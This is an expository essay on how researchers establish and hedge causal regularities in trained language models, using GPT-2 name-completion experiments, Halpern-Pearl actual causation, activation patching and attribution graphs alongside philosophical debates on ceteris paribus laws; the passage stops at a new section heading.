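# Stating, testing and trusting partly understood causal regularities in learned systems

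## What a causal regularity in a trained model is

A causal regularity in a trained AI model is a general dependence of an outcome, E, on a factor, C, meaning that changing C changes E within some range of conditions. E is usually a feature of the model's output. C may be a phrase in the prompt (the text a user gives the model), an intermediate number the model computes, or a set of training examples. Researchers often establish such a dependence before they know the rule behind it, and still use it to predict what the model will do, correct the model, or argue that it is safe. Whether they should rely on it depends on exactly what they have found. Stating that precisely requires terms from machine learning and the theory of causation.

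### How a language model arrives at its next word

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is. Tokens are whole words or pieces of words; "camembert" might split into "cam", "emb" and "ert" (Millière and Buckner, *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*). The unfinished sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which is naturally followed by "Mary", has become a standard example for studying how models do this internally. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested thousands of sentences of this type on GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by current standards.

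GPT-2 small has about 124 million weights, adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start random. Training runs the model over a very large body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. The weights don't change after training. Nobody wrote a rule about Mary and John into GPT-2 small, so whatever makes it output "Mary" came from training.

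Activations, unlike weights, are different for every input. As GPT-2 small processes the sentence, it keeps a list of 768 numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each of the model's 12 layers adds to these lists, using 12 attention heads and an MLP block. The attention heads move information between positions. At the final word "to", for example, a head computes a weight for each word so far, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from those words. Only the attention heads can carry information about "Mary" to the end of the sentence, where the model makes its prediction. The MLP block, a small neural network (short for "multilayer perceptron"), then transforms each position's list separately. After the last layer, a final multiplication turns the list at "to" into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities.

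Wang and colleagues found that the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences of the Mary and John type. Its average lead was 3.56, and a lead of that size means odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because every other token in the vocabulary also receives some probability.

### Cause as a difference under intervention

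Researchers in this field usually define what it means to *cause* an output, such as the answer "Mary", in terms of interventions. An intervention sets one variable from outside while the rest of the system responds by its own rules. Millière and Buckner define a direct cause in the form most philosophers of science would recognise: X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, with all other variables held fixed. The relation has a direction, since changing Y need not change X. Philosophers have long compared causes to handles on their effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* surveys the versions of this idea and their difficulties.

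Correlation is much weaker than causal regularity. If someone throws block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but as Millière and Buckner point out, that would hardly show that the pond represents the word. Similarly, a model's activations contain a lot of information that can be recovered without showing that the model represents it.

A recent experiment on GPT-2 small shows how much the two can differ. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran the model on 300 sentences of the Mary and John type and counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. This test is stricter than comparing the two names' logits, and the model failed it 61 times. They then examined its activations with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses activations as a long list of "features", most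 of which are zero for any one input. One feature out of 24,576 was on average about 56 times stronger on failures than on successes. Its automatically generated label concerned cryptographic keys, and it was nearly inactive unless the object being given was "the keys". The model failed on 93.3% of those 45 sentences, compared with 7.5% of the sentences with the seven other objects.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the word disrupts the choice of name by activating a feature that represents encryption. They subtracted the feature's contribution at every position and ran the 45 sentences again. If the feature were responsible, accuracy should have recovered, but the number of right answers fell from three to two. The cause could lie in several features together or in an earlier layer, and they leave both possibilities open.

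The phrase "the keys" does affect the failure rate. A program picked the object for each sentence at random, so comparing objects amounts to an experiment on the input, and the failure rate for "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93.3% across five random versions of the test set. The reason is unclear. One mundane possibility is that "the keys to" makes "the house" or "the car" a likely continuation, which this scoring would count as a failure.

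### Pearl's three kinds of question

In *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019), Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels by the information needed to answer them.

Association, the lowest level, concerns P(y | x), the probability of y given that one *observes* x. In Pearl's example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss as well. For the Mary and John sentence, one such question is how often the model outputs "Mary" when a given activation is high. One can answer it just by watching the model run. The cryptographic feature is also an answer at this level.

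A question of intervention concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that someone *sets* x. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two halves of the example, so that Mary's name occurred twice, as John's did. The share of cases in which the wrong name had the higher logit rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. To check whether any extra sentence would have this effect, they also tried versions that repeated John's name instead. The share was then 0.4%, so the increase came from repeating Mary's name.

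Counterfactual questions are about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Pearl writes P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, y′) for the probability that y would have occurred had X been x, given that X was in fact x′ and the outcome was y′. For example, if GPT-2 small has just produced "Mary", we can ask whether it would still have produced "Mary" in that run had her name occurred twice in the prompt.

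If a program always takes the highest-scoring token, one simply changes the prompt and runs the model again. Often, though, the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, and then a second run mixes the effect of the change with fresh luck. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, handle this by separating the network, which is deterministic, from the draw. To each token's logit ℓ(w) they add an independent random number U(w) from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, and output the token with the largest sum:

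w = argmax [ℓ(w) + U(w)]

This reproduces the softmax probabilities exactly. Given the sampled word, one can infer which values of U could have produced it, hold those values fixed, and change only the logits.

A simplified case with just the two names shows what this yields. Let Mary's lead be 3.56 in the original sentence and 1.23 once her name is repeated, which are the averages Wang and colleagues report. "Mary" came out, so John's random number exceeded Mary's by less than 3.56. "John" would have come out instead if it exceeded hers by more than 1.23. The difference between two Gumbel numbers follows the logistic curve σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>), so the share of "Mary" runs that the change would have flipped is

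[σ(3.56) − σ(1.23)] / σ(3.56) = (0.972 − 0.774) / 0.972 ≈ 0.20

The answer is about one run in five if we assume that the draw works this way. Other procedures can give the same probabilities under every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice because it is simple and has long been used in research on decision-making.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021) proves that data from one level of the hierarchy almost always leave questions at higher levels undetermined. In *Position* (2026), Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as asserting something at a higher level than their evidence came from.

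Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims about language models largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That sounds too strong for a system anyone can run again. Pearl argued that ordinary experiments can't test counterfactuals because nobody can take a patient who received a drug and see how the same patient would have fared without it. With a network, one can do very nearly that. But Joshi and colleagues have a point about what else stays fixed. Overwriting one activation also changes how later layers process everything else, so we need to specify what "the same run, except for this" holds constant.

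### Where the cause lies, and what the regularity is about

Researchers can intervene on a trained model in three main places. They can change the input, by repeating Mary's name or swapping the drink for the keys. They can keep the input the same and overwrite an activation partway through, as Moghadasi and Ghaderi did. Or they can change the training data, say by removing most sentences in which one person gives something to another, and retrain the model from scratch. Retraining changes the model's behavior through its weights, which researchers can also edit directly. Testing changes to the training data takes by far the most computation, because each trial requires training a new model.

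A single output can have all of these causes at once. The same "Mary" can depend on the words of the prompt, on what an attention head computed from them, and on the model's training text. The question "What caused this output?" therefore has no single answer until we specify which of these to vary.

A regularity in how the model works is also different from a regularity in the world that the model may have picked up. People seldom give things to themselves, so in ordinary English the receiver is someone other than the giver. What GPT-2 small computes may be closer to "favour the name that occurs only once". Both rules lead to "Mary" in the original sentence. Adding "Mary had a good day" moves the model's scores towards "John", although the rule about giving still leads to "Mary". Wang and colleagues caution that they do not fully understand what happens inside the model in these cases. Joshi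 and colleagues list reasons to expect such mismatches, including the model's architecture and the course its training happened to take. Evidence about the network can establish a regularity in the model, but establishing the one about giving also requires evidence about people.

### What "partly understood" means

In most sciences, a regularity is partly understood because some of the facts are out of reach. In a trained model all the facts are available, but we lack a description of them at a level people can use. Anyone with the weights can follow every multiplication that leads from the sentence to "Mary", and can repeat the computation as often as they like. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab find it somewhat paradoxical that the causal relations between all the components are available, yet questions such as whether the model is safe to deploy remain hard to answer. Millière and Buckner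 note that one could write out an entire language model as a single enormous formula, but that the formula alone would not explain what the network does in a given context. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the weights to a compiled computer program, which a machine can execute but a person can hardly read.

That description can be incomplete in four ways, and they are worth keeping apart because different evidence would fill each of them.

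Someone may know the general pattern without knowing all its exceptions. Moghadasi and Ghaderi meant the eight objects in their sentences to be interchangeable, and noticed the trouble with "the keys" only while analysing their results. No one would have expected it from the statement "GPT-2 small completes these sentences with the right name".

The part not yet understood may instead be the mechanism. Wang and colleagues got unusually far in explaining one, tracing the behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, but the role of the MLP blocks remained unclear. The model still did the task well after they removed any single MLP block other than the first, but could not do it at all after they removed every block except the first.

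The range over which the pattern holds may also be unknown. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates and 100 English first names, and we can't tell from those sentences whether the same dependence would appear with three people in the shop, or in French. This differs from an unknown exception, which is a failure within a range someone has claimed, because here no one has yet specified the range. It is similarly unclear how far the pattern extends to other models. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, a larger model in the same family, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads acting directly on the output, but not all of them attended to the two names.

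Finally, someone can be quite sure what caused a single outcome without knowing the general rule. Suppose the model fails on one sentence about the keys, but gives the right name when someone replaces "the keys" with "a drink". The choice of object made the difference for that sentence, but the swap doesn't show whether the rule behind it concerns this one word, words with a second technical meaning, or phrases that English often continues with "the".

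## Explaining one output without knowing the general rule

When GPT-2 small fails on a sentence but succeeds once "the keys" is replaced with "a drink", it is natural to conclude that "the keys" caused the failure, even though nobody can yet state a rule connecting the two. Philosophers disagree about whether this conclusion implies that such a rule exists. Donald Davidson's "Causal Relations" (1967) and Elizabeth Anscombe's "Causality and Determination" (1971) give opposite answers. Sosa and Tooley's *Causation* (1993) reprints both papers.

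### Does a single cause need a law?

Davidson argues roughly as follows.

1. Causes and effects are particular events, and a causal statement about them stays true however we describe them. If a fall from a ladder killed Smith, and Smith was the first man on the moon, then the fall killed the first man on the moon.
2. A description can leave things out without the event lacking them. People object that striking a match was only part of the cause of its lighting, since the match also had to be dry. But this striking was the striking of a dry match, whether or not anyone mentions it.
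3. Laws connect kinds of events, so an event falls under a law only when we describe it in suitable terms. "What the neighbours complained about" appears in no law of physics, even if they were complaining about a short circuit.
4. Whenever one event causes another, some pair of descriptions fits them such that a true law, together with the fact that the first event occurred, implies that it caused the second.

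It follows that someone who knows that one event caused another also knows that some law covers the case, but need not know which law. Davidson thought this reconciled the view that every causal statement rests on a law with the view that we can know a cause without knowing any law.

The argument depends most on the fourth premise, which Davidson defends only briefly, by remarking that rough generalisations about matches are evidence that exact laws exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism*, John McDowell later objected that nothing else in Davidson's framework requires the premise, unless one needs it to defend materialism.

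Anscombe denies that when an effect occurs in one case and not in an apparently similar one, there must be some further relevant difference. For her, causation consists in an effect coming from its cause, as a child comes from its parents. Whether similar causes always have similar effects is a further question. If I catch a disease after a single contact with someone who has it, I caught it from that person, even though a doctor could not have predicted whether I would. Anscombe argues that blaming the doctor's ignorance of some conditions assumes there is a complete set of conditions to know, and that we understand "I caught it from him" without settling whether there is.

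Davidson also allows that we can know a cause without knowing its law, so the disease example doesn't distinguish his view from Anscombe's. Her better case is a ball bouncing down through rows of pins. She argues that we have no ground for saying its path was the only possible one unless we already believe a theory that implies it. This is an argument against assuming a law in advance, but it doesn't show that there are causes without laws.

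A trained network's program and weights, together with any random numbers used to pick the next token, fix its output for every input. An exceptionless law therefore covers every run, and researchers have a copy of it. Anscombe would not grant in general that cases with different outcomes must differ in some relevant way, but that assumption is true here. So the three sentences about the keys that GPT-2 small got right must differ in some relevant way from the ones it got wrong.

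Having the law is of limited help because it describes weights and activations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* points out that Davidson's principle requires a covering law but does not specify its vocabulary. A researcher can therefore know the entire law and still have no generalisation about keys and names. In practice, much like Anscombe's doctor, the researcher can trace a failure back to "the keys" but cannot say beforehand which three sentences would escape it.

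### A definition of actual cause

Neither philosopher offers a test for picking out the causes of one output from the many thousands of numbers computed to produce it. Under the "but-for" test that lawyers use, A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test gives the wrong answer when a second cause would have produced B anyway. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have broken even without Suzy's throw.

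Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. The definition applies to a model made of variables and equations, in a particular situation that fixes the values of all of them. X can be one variable or several, and x stands for their actual values. X = x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

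- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually occur.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set of variables W, such that φ fails when we set X to x′ and hold W at its actual values w. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then so did dropping it and sneezing.

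AC2 is the but-for test, except that we may hold other variables at their actual values. To apply it to the bottle, we need a variable for whether Billy's rock hits, which happens only if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. Billy's rock didn't hit, so we can hold that variable at "no". If we then cancel Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If we cancel Billy's throw instead, the bottle still breaks whichever variables we hold at their actual values, so his throw is not a cause.

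A toy network has two internal units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. In the actual run, both units are 1.

| Change to the run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who removes one unit at a time sees no change and concludes that neither matters. On Halpern's definition, A alone fails AC2 because setting it to 0 leaves the output at 1, whether we leave B free or hold it at its actual value of 1. B alone fails for the same reason. The pair meets all three conditions, since both units and the output were 1 (AC1), setting both units to 0 changes the output to 0 (AC2), and neither unit satisfies AC2 alone (AC3). So the cause is A and B together, and Halpern calls each unit part of a cause.

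The two earlier versions instead count A and B each as a cause in its own right. The 2001 version of AC2 lets us set W to values it did not actually have, so we may switch B off and observe that the output then depends on A. As a safeguard, it also requires φ to still hold with X at its actual value and W at its new one, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. The 2005 version requires φ to hold as well when only some of the variables in W take their new values. Halpern doubts that anyone can prove one definition right, and thinks we can at most show that a definition is useful. The choice hardly matters for the toy network, since A and B both belong in the explanation on every version, and a researcher who removes them one at a time finds neither.

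### Redundant causes and chains that break

Most causal methods in interpretability change one component at a time. In activation patching, for example, researchers copy an activation from a run on another input and measure how the output changes. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that such methods therefore systematically miss redundant causes, and that measuring effects on a continuous scale does not solve the problem.

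For example, suppose the output is σ(6A + 6B − 3), where units A and B are each 0 or 1 and σ is the logistic curve, which flattens out near 0 and 1. With both units on, the output is 0.9999. Removing either one lowers it to 0.953, a drop of less than 0.05, while removing both lowers it to 0.047. A researcher who keeps only components with an individual effect of at least 0.1 would discard both, although together they account for nearly the whole output.

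It is unclear how common this strict, simultaneous redundancy is in practice. When Mueller wrote in July 2024, nobody had demonstrated it in the components of a large language model. Components' effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. Looser redundancy is widespread, since engineers can prune many of a model's weights without much loss of performance.

Researchers have, however, found the equivalent of Billy's rock in language models. Philosophers call such cases preemption. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed them, other heads that had been contributing little began copying the name instead. The team called these backup heads. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described similar compensation between layers as the "hydra effect". Mueller classes both as preemption. A researcher who removes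 only the copying heads will underestimate their effect, because the backups make up for the loss. Halpern's definition suggests removing the copying heads while holding the backups at the values they had in the original run.

Backups are also fairly easy to find once someone knows which components they stand in for, because removing those components shows what becomes important. Simultaneous redundancy offers no such starting point. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which makes 10,296 pairs to test and about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> possible subsets. Mueller suggests building up sets greedily, one component at a time, and switching components on as well as off. In the A OR B network, if both units start at 0, switching on either one changes the output to 1, so each cause can be found separately. Switching on one unit at a time would fail if the output required both, but then removing either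 one would reveal its effect.

Mueller's other problem is that C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depended on the ducking and the ducking depended on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Inferring that C depends on A is safe if every path from A to C runs through B and A can make B take any of its possible values. Mueller doubts that single neurons or attention heads often meet these conditions, since each has many inputs and there are many routes around it.

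Researchers therefore have to choose whether an explanation should include components that don't affect the final output. An earlier study traced how Pythia 70M, a small open model, continues a numbered list with "4" after "1", "2" and "3". It kept only components that affected the output, and a feature for "the next item in a sequence" appeared in the fourth layer with nothing leading up to it. Mueller reran the method to explain that feature, and found detectors for particular numbers feeding detectors for lists of numbers, which fed detectors for increasing sequences. The rerun also found features for numbered citations, which probably reflect the texts used more than how the model counts. Dropping the requirement that every component affect the output fills in missing steps, but also adds a lot of irrelevant detail.

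### The capital of the state containing Dallas

One of the most detailed explanations of a single output concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked whether the model works out that the state is Texas or has just memorised that Dallas and "capital" go with Austin.

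They used an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. They first train a substitute for the model's MLP blocks. For Haiku the largest has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at an average token. For the chosen prompt they then add correction terms, so that the substitute's output exactly matches the model's, and they freeze how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier word. After that, the direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

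influence(s → t) = activation of s × weight from s to t

The influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so researchers can trace an output back step by step. The full graph of these influences can have millions of connections. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth. Researchers then group related features by hand and label each group, for example "Texas" or "say a capital".

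In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also shows direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model uses two-step reasoning and a shortcut at the same time.

All of this describes the substitute, so they tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model answered with something other than a capital. In the most telling test, they used a matching prompt about Oakland to identify the features that stood for California. They then suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

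The swap is better evidence than the suppression experiments, because damaging a network can spoil an answer in many ways but is unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features researchers inserted. The word "Dallas" was still in the prompt, so the shortcut was not enough to preserve "Austin". We can't infer from the swap how much the shortcut contributed to the original answer, because the swap suppressed one state's features and promoted another's at the same time.

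Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. Their graphs take attention as given, so they show what information moved between words but not why it moved. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but missed how the model picked out 1945. The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when suppressing those features affected the output.

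The tests have weaknesses too. Ameisen and colleagues usually altered whole groups of features and chose the layer where this had the largest effect. They also compared how the substitute and the real model respond to the same disturbance. One layer later, the two responses pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would be identical), but the gap grew considerably over later layers. Long chains in a graph therefore deserve less trust than short ones. Given Mueller's point about chains, it also matters that the Dallas experiments checked the final answer as well as the individual links.

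### What a rerun settles

"Had the Texas features been off and the California features on, this prompt would have produced 'Sacramento'" is a counterfactual about a single prompt, a kind of claim that Joshi and colleagues consider largely unverifiable. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and we ask what it would have output if its layer 5 activation had been the one it computes for "The Colosseum is in". They use Pearl's three-step method. Abduction infers the hidden circumstances that produced the actual run, action changes the chosen variable, and prediction works out the consequences with those circumstances held fixed. They argue that activation patching carries out only the action, because the other two steps need a causal model that researchers lack.

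For activations, though, researchers do have that model. Abduction is easy because the circumstances behind a network's output are its weights, the prompt and any random numbers used in sampling, all of which a researcher can store. Prediction means running the remaining layers, whose equations are the program itself. If the arithmetic is reproducible, the rerun computes the answer to the Eiffel Tower question. Mueller, who co-wrote *Position*, had written two years earlier that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks for this reason. Joshi and colleagues define a component as necessary for an output if setting it to zero would have changed that output on that prompt, which takes one extra run to check.

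Their claim is therefore too strong for statements about activations, at least for people with access to the weights. It is much more plausible for the statements researchers usually want to make, which are about more than the numbers they changed.

One reason is that "if this head had been off" does not specify what happens to the rest of the model. Suppose someone removes the heads that copy Mary's name. If the backup heads are free to respond, the model may still output "Mary", but if they are frozen at their original values, it may not. Both reruns are correct. The first tests whether disabling those heads would change the model's behaviour, and the second tests which heads produced the original answer. The experimenter must also choose what value replaces the original activation, since the phrase does not specify that either.

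A rerun also doesn't establish what an activation means. The experimenters changed a set of numbers, which they labeled "California" based on other texts in which those features are active. The Sacramento result supports the label, but such labels are often wrong. Ameisen and colleagues studied simple addition, where they could check every feature against all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. From example texts alone, they had concluded that one feature was for any sum ending in 5. The full check showed that it was for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the subtly different ways of refusing a request.

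A rerun also covers only one input, and different features can produce the same words on different inputs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature that was active on all twelve. A correct explanation for one of those prompts could therefore name a feature that is inactive on another.

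## Stating a regularity whose exceptions are not all known

A correct explanation of one output may not apply to the next prompt, so predicting what a model will do requires generalising. The obvious generalisation about GPT-2 small, that it completes sentences of the Mary and John type with the right name, is false under Moghadasi and Ghaderi's strict scoring because of "the keys". A researcher who still finds the generalisation useful may add "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*, a hedge used in economic writing since at least 1295. Philosophers disagree about whether a generalisation hedged this way still commits the person stating it to anything.

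### False without the hedge, empty with it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) presents the problem as a dilemma. "All As are Bs" is false if even one A is not a B, and generalisations in biology, psychology and economics usually have such exceptions. "All As are Bs if nothing interferes" seems safer only because one can blame every exception on interference. Earman and Roberts (1999) doubt that anyone can describe in finite terms everything that would count as interference, so the clause seems hopelessly vague.

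Marc Lange's example of an empty hedge is a runner who claims to be able to run a four-minute mile. After each failure the runner adds a condition, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March". It soon becomes clear that no result would count against the claim. A researcher could defend the generalisation about GPT-2 small in the same way, by calling "the keys" interference and then saying the same of the next object that produces an exception.

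Lange doesn't think all open-ended hedges are like this. Lange (2002) gives an example from the eighteenth-century British navy, in which men who weren't aristocrats didn't become commissioned officers unless they had an aristocratic patron, committed fraud, showed unusual gallantry as sailors, or something like that. Readers can tell roughly what else would explain away an exception and what would be a real counterexample. But nobody knows which other objects are like the keys in the way that matters, so "except for the keys and things like that" wouldn't tell readers which other exceptions to expect.

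### What has to be equal

Schurz (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Laws*, distinguishes two easily confused kinds of hedge. A comparative hedge requires other factors to stay the same. "Other things being equal, a driver with more alcohol in the blood is more likely to have an accident" compares situations that differ only in the alcohol and its effects. An exclusive hedge requires disturbing factors to be absent. For example, planets move in ellipses only if no large force besides the sun's gravity acts on them, and holding another large force constant would not be enough. The claim that rising demand raises prices needs both hedges, because supply has to stay the same and there must be no price controls.

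An exclusive hedge is definite if it lists what it excludes, and indefinite if it excludes whatever might interfere. "Birds can fly" normally has an indefinite hedge, because no finite list of injuries and illnesses would cover every bird that can't fly.

| Hedge | A claim about GPT-2 small |
|---|---|
| Comparative | Repeating Mary's name lowers her lead over John if the rest of the prompt stays the same. |
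| Exclusive, definite | The model gives the right name if the object is not "the keys". |
| Exclusive, indefinite | The model gives the right name if nothing interferes. |

Even with the known exception listed, the definite version is still false, because the model also failed on 7.5% of the sentences about other objects.

Comparative claims are much easier to test, because the experimenter doesn't need a list of the other factors. The experimenter splits a sample at random into two groups, changes X in only one of them, and compares Y. Random assignment gives both groups the same mix of every other factor, known or unknown, apart from chance differences. If Y differs between the groups by more than chance would explain, the experiment supports the claim, at least for the population that supplied the sample. The result can still mislead if changing X also changes something else that affects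 Y. For example, a new way of teaching may beat the old one only because its novelty motivates the teachers.

Experimenters can run a network twice on the same prompt with a single change between runs, so the other factors are equal in every pair and not just on average. The change can still have side effects, which is why Wang and colleagues needed their comparison sentences about John.

A comparative claim may also hold for some values of the other factors and fail for others. Schurz proved that X has its effect on Y regardless of the other factors only if the causes of Y don't interact, in a sense he defines. A and B do interact in the toy network that outputs 1 if either is on, so the claim "other things being equal, switching A off changes the output" is true only while B is off.

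### Completing the conditions

Jerry Fodor answers the dilemma by arguing that the missing conditions exist even if the science has no words for them. Suppose A is a mental state, such as wanting a drink, and R is the physical state that realises it in a particular person. A condition C is a "completer" if R and C together are strictly sufficient for some behaviour B, while neither is sufficient alone. A neurologist or a physicist might be able to describe C even if a psychologist cannot.

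Stephen Schiffer objected that many different physical states can realise one mental state, and that some of them probably lack completers. Fodor then allowed a realiser to lack a completer for one law, provided it has completers for many other laws about the same mental state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that this change let in absurd laws, such as "If people are thirsty, they eat salt", which comes out true because thirst figures in many other good generalisations.

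Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey compare a hedge to a cheque, because whoever asserts "ceteris paribus, As are Bs" promises that whenever an A is not a B, some factor explains the failure, and that there is evidence for this factor apart from the failure itself. The runner can't keep this promise, since only the failures suggest that Tuesdays matter.

Their test still excludes very little. Earman and Roberts give the example of a supposed law that, ceteris paribus, spherical bodies conduct electricity. It passes the test because whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and one can examine that structure independently. Schurz showed that the test requires hardly more than that whether each A is a B has a deterministic cause that can be identified independently. He pointed out that accounts like these count "people who look to the right see a kangaroo" as a true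 hedged law.

This objection is especially damaging for claims about networks. Much of science can't assume determinism, but a network is deterministic apart from the random sampling of tokens. The claim "Ceteris paribus, GPT-2 small completes any sentence about a store with 'kangaroo'" would pass almost automatically, because the activations explain every failure and anyone with the weights can inspect them. So being able to explain each exception afterwards is no evidence that researchers have found a regularity.

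A more modest proposal is to take the completing conditions from the data analysis. Kowalenko, in *Ceteris Paribus-Laws*, discusses studies of infants whose mothers smoked during pregnancy. Researchers can't ethically assign pregnant women to smoke, so they compare smokers with non-smokers using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others in the equation constant. One team began with 13 candidate factors, including the infant's age and weight and any family history of asthma. Kowalenko reads "ceteris paribus, smoking in pregnancy impairs infants' lung function" as referring to the factors the researchers controlled for and implying that all others are irrelevant given the evidence. "Ceteris paribus" then has definite content, even though nobody fully understood the biology when the US Surgeon General accepted the causal link in a 2004 report.

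A hedge of Kowalenko's kind can't protect a generalisation from exceptions that nobody has thought of. In "The keys", nobody had reason beforehand to think the object mattered, so such a hedge would have treated it as irrelevant. The generalisation would then have been false and needed revision. This drawback is acceptable because the hedge gives the claim definite content.

### Tendencies and normal cases

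John Stuart Mill avoided exceptions by treating laws as statements about tendencies. Heavy bodies tend to fall, and even a balloon has this tendency while the air holds it up. Nancy Cartwright and Peter Lipton later developed this view, Lipton in *All Else Being Equal* (1999). The view explains why people care what happens under ideal conditions, since a tendency measured in isolation can help predict what happens when several act together. But such predictions require a rule for combining tendencies, like the one physicists have for forces.

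Networks have such a rule only in part. Each component adds its numbers to the residual stream, so an attention head that pushes towards "Mary" can go on doing so when another component pushes harder towards "the". However, what a head adds depends on what it receives from earlier layers, as the backup heads show. Lipton himself also raised the more general objection that describing a tendency requires specifying the conditions under which it will show itself, which the hedge left unspecified.

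Other philosophers read "ceteris paribus" as "normally". Schurz argues that "birds can normally fly" implies that most birds can, which one can check by counting. He reasons from evolution that organisms that were rarely in their normal state would not have survived. Wolfgang Spohn instead takes normal conditions to be those that a rational person expects, or at least doesn't rule out.

A language model's normal behaviour depends heavily on who chose the prompts. GPT-2 small normally succeeded on Moghadasi and Ghaderi's sentences, but few of them were about the keys. If half of them had been, the same failure rates would have given about 50% failures overall. Training favours weights that predict ordinary text well, so it may provide a rough equivalent of a natural environment, but researchers' templates and prompts designed to make a model misbehave can be very different from ordinary text.

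Theories of invariance, such as James Woodward's, replace the hedge with a statement of the changes under which a generalisation continues to hold.

### The sceptics

Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, deny that there are any hedged laws, in physics or elsewhere. They consider some hedges merely lazy. For example, a heated metal bar lengthens in proportion to the rise in temperature, but not if someone hammers on one end or encases it in something rigid. Lange had suggested that the list of such conditions never ends, but Earman and colleagues reply that it is endless only for people who avoid the vocabulary of physics, since the relation holds exactly whenever no external stresses act on the bar's boundary. They recommend more research when the conditions are not yet known. If nobody could ever state the conditions, they think the hedge makes an otherwise good claim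 untestable, and that scientists who write "ceteris paribus" are at best pointing to some more respectable claim.

Their point about vocabulary also applies to networks. GPT-2 small accepts at most 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, so a complete list of exceptions to a regularity in its behavior exists in principle, but it is far too long to check. A short description of those exceptions might have to refer to what happens inside the model, much as "external stress" replaces an endless list of hammers and casings.

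The objection about testing proves less than it might seem to, because it concerns the claim that all Fs are Gs, ceteris paribus. It doesn't affect comparative claims, which randomised experiments can test. Glymour, in *A Semantics and Methodology for Ceteris Paribus Hypotheses*, also argues that investigators can verify or refute at least some hedged claims in the limit. Roughly, this means that someone who kept collecting evidence would eventually settle on the right verdict, perhaps without ever knowing it was final.

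### Strevens's target mechanism

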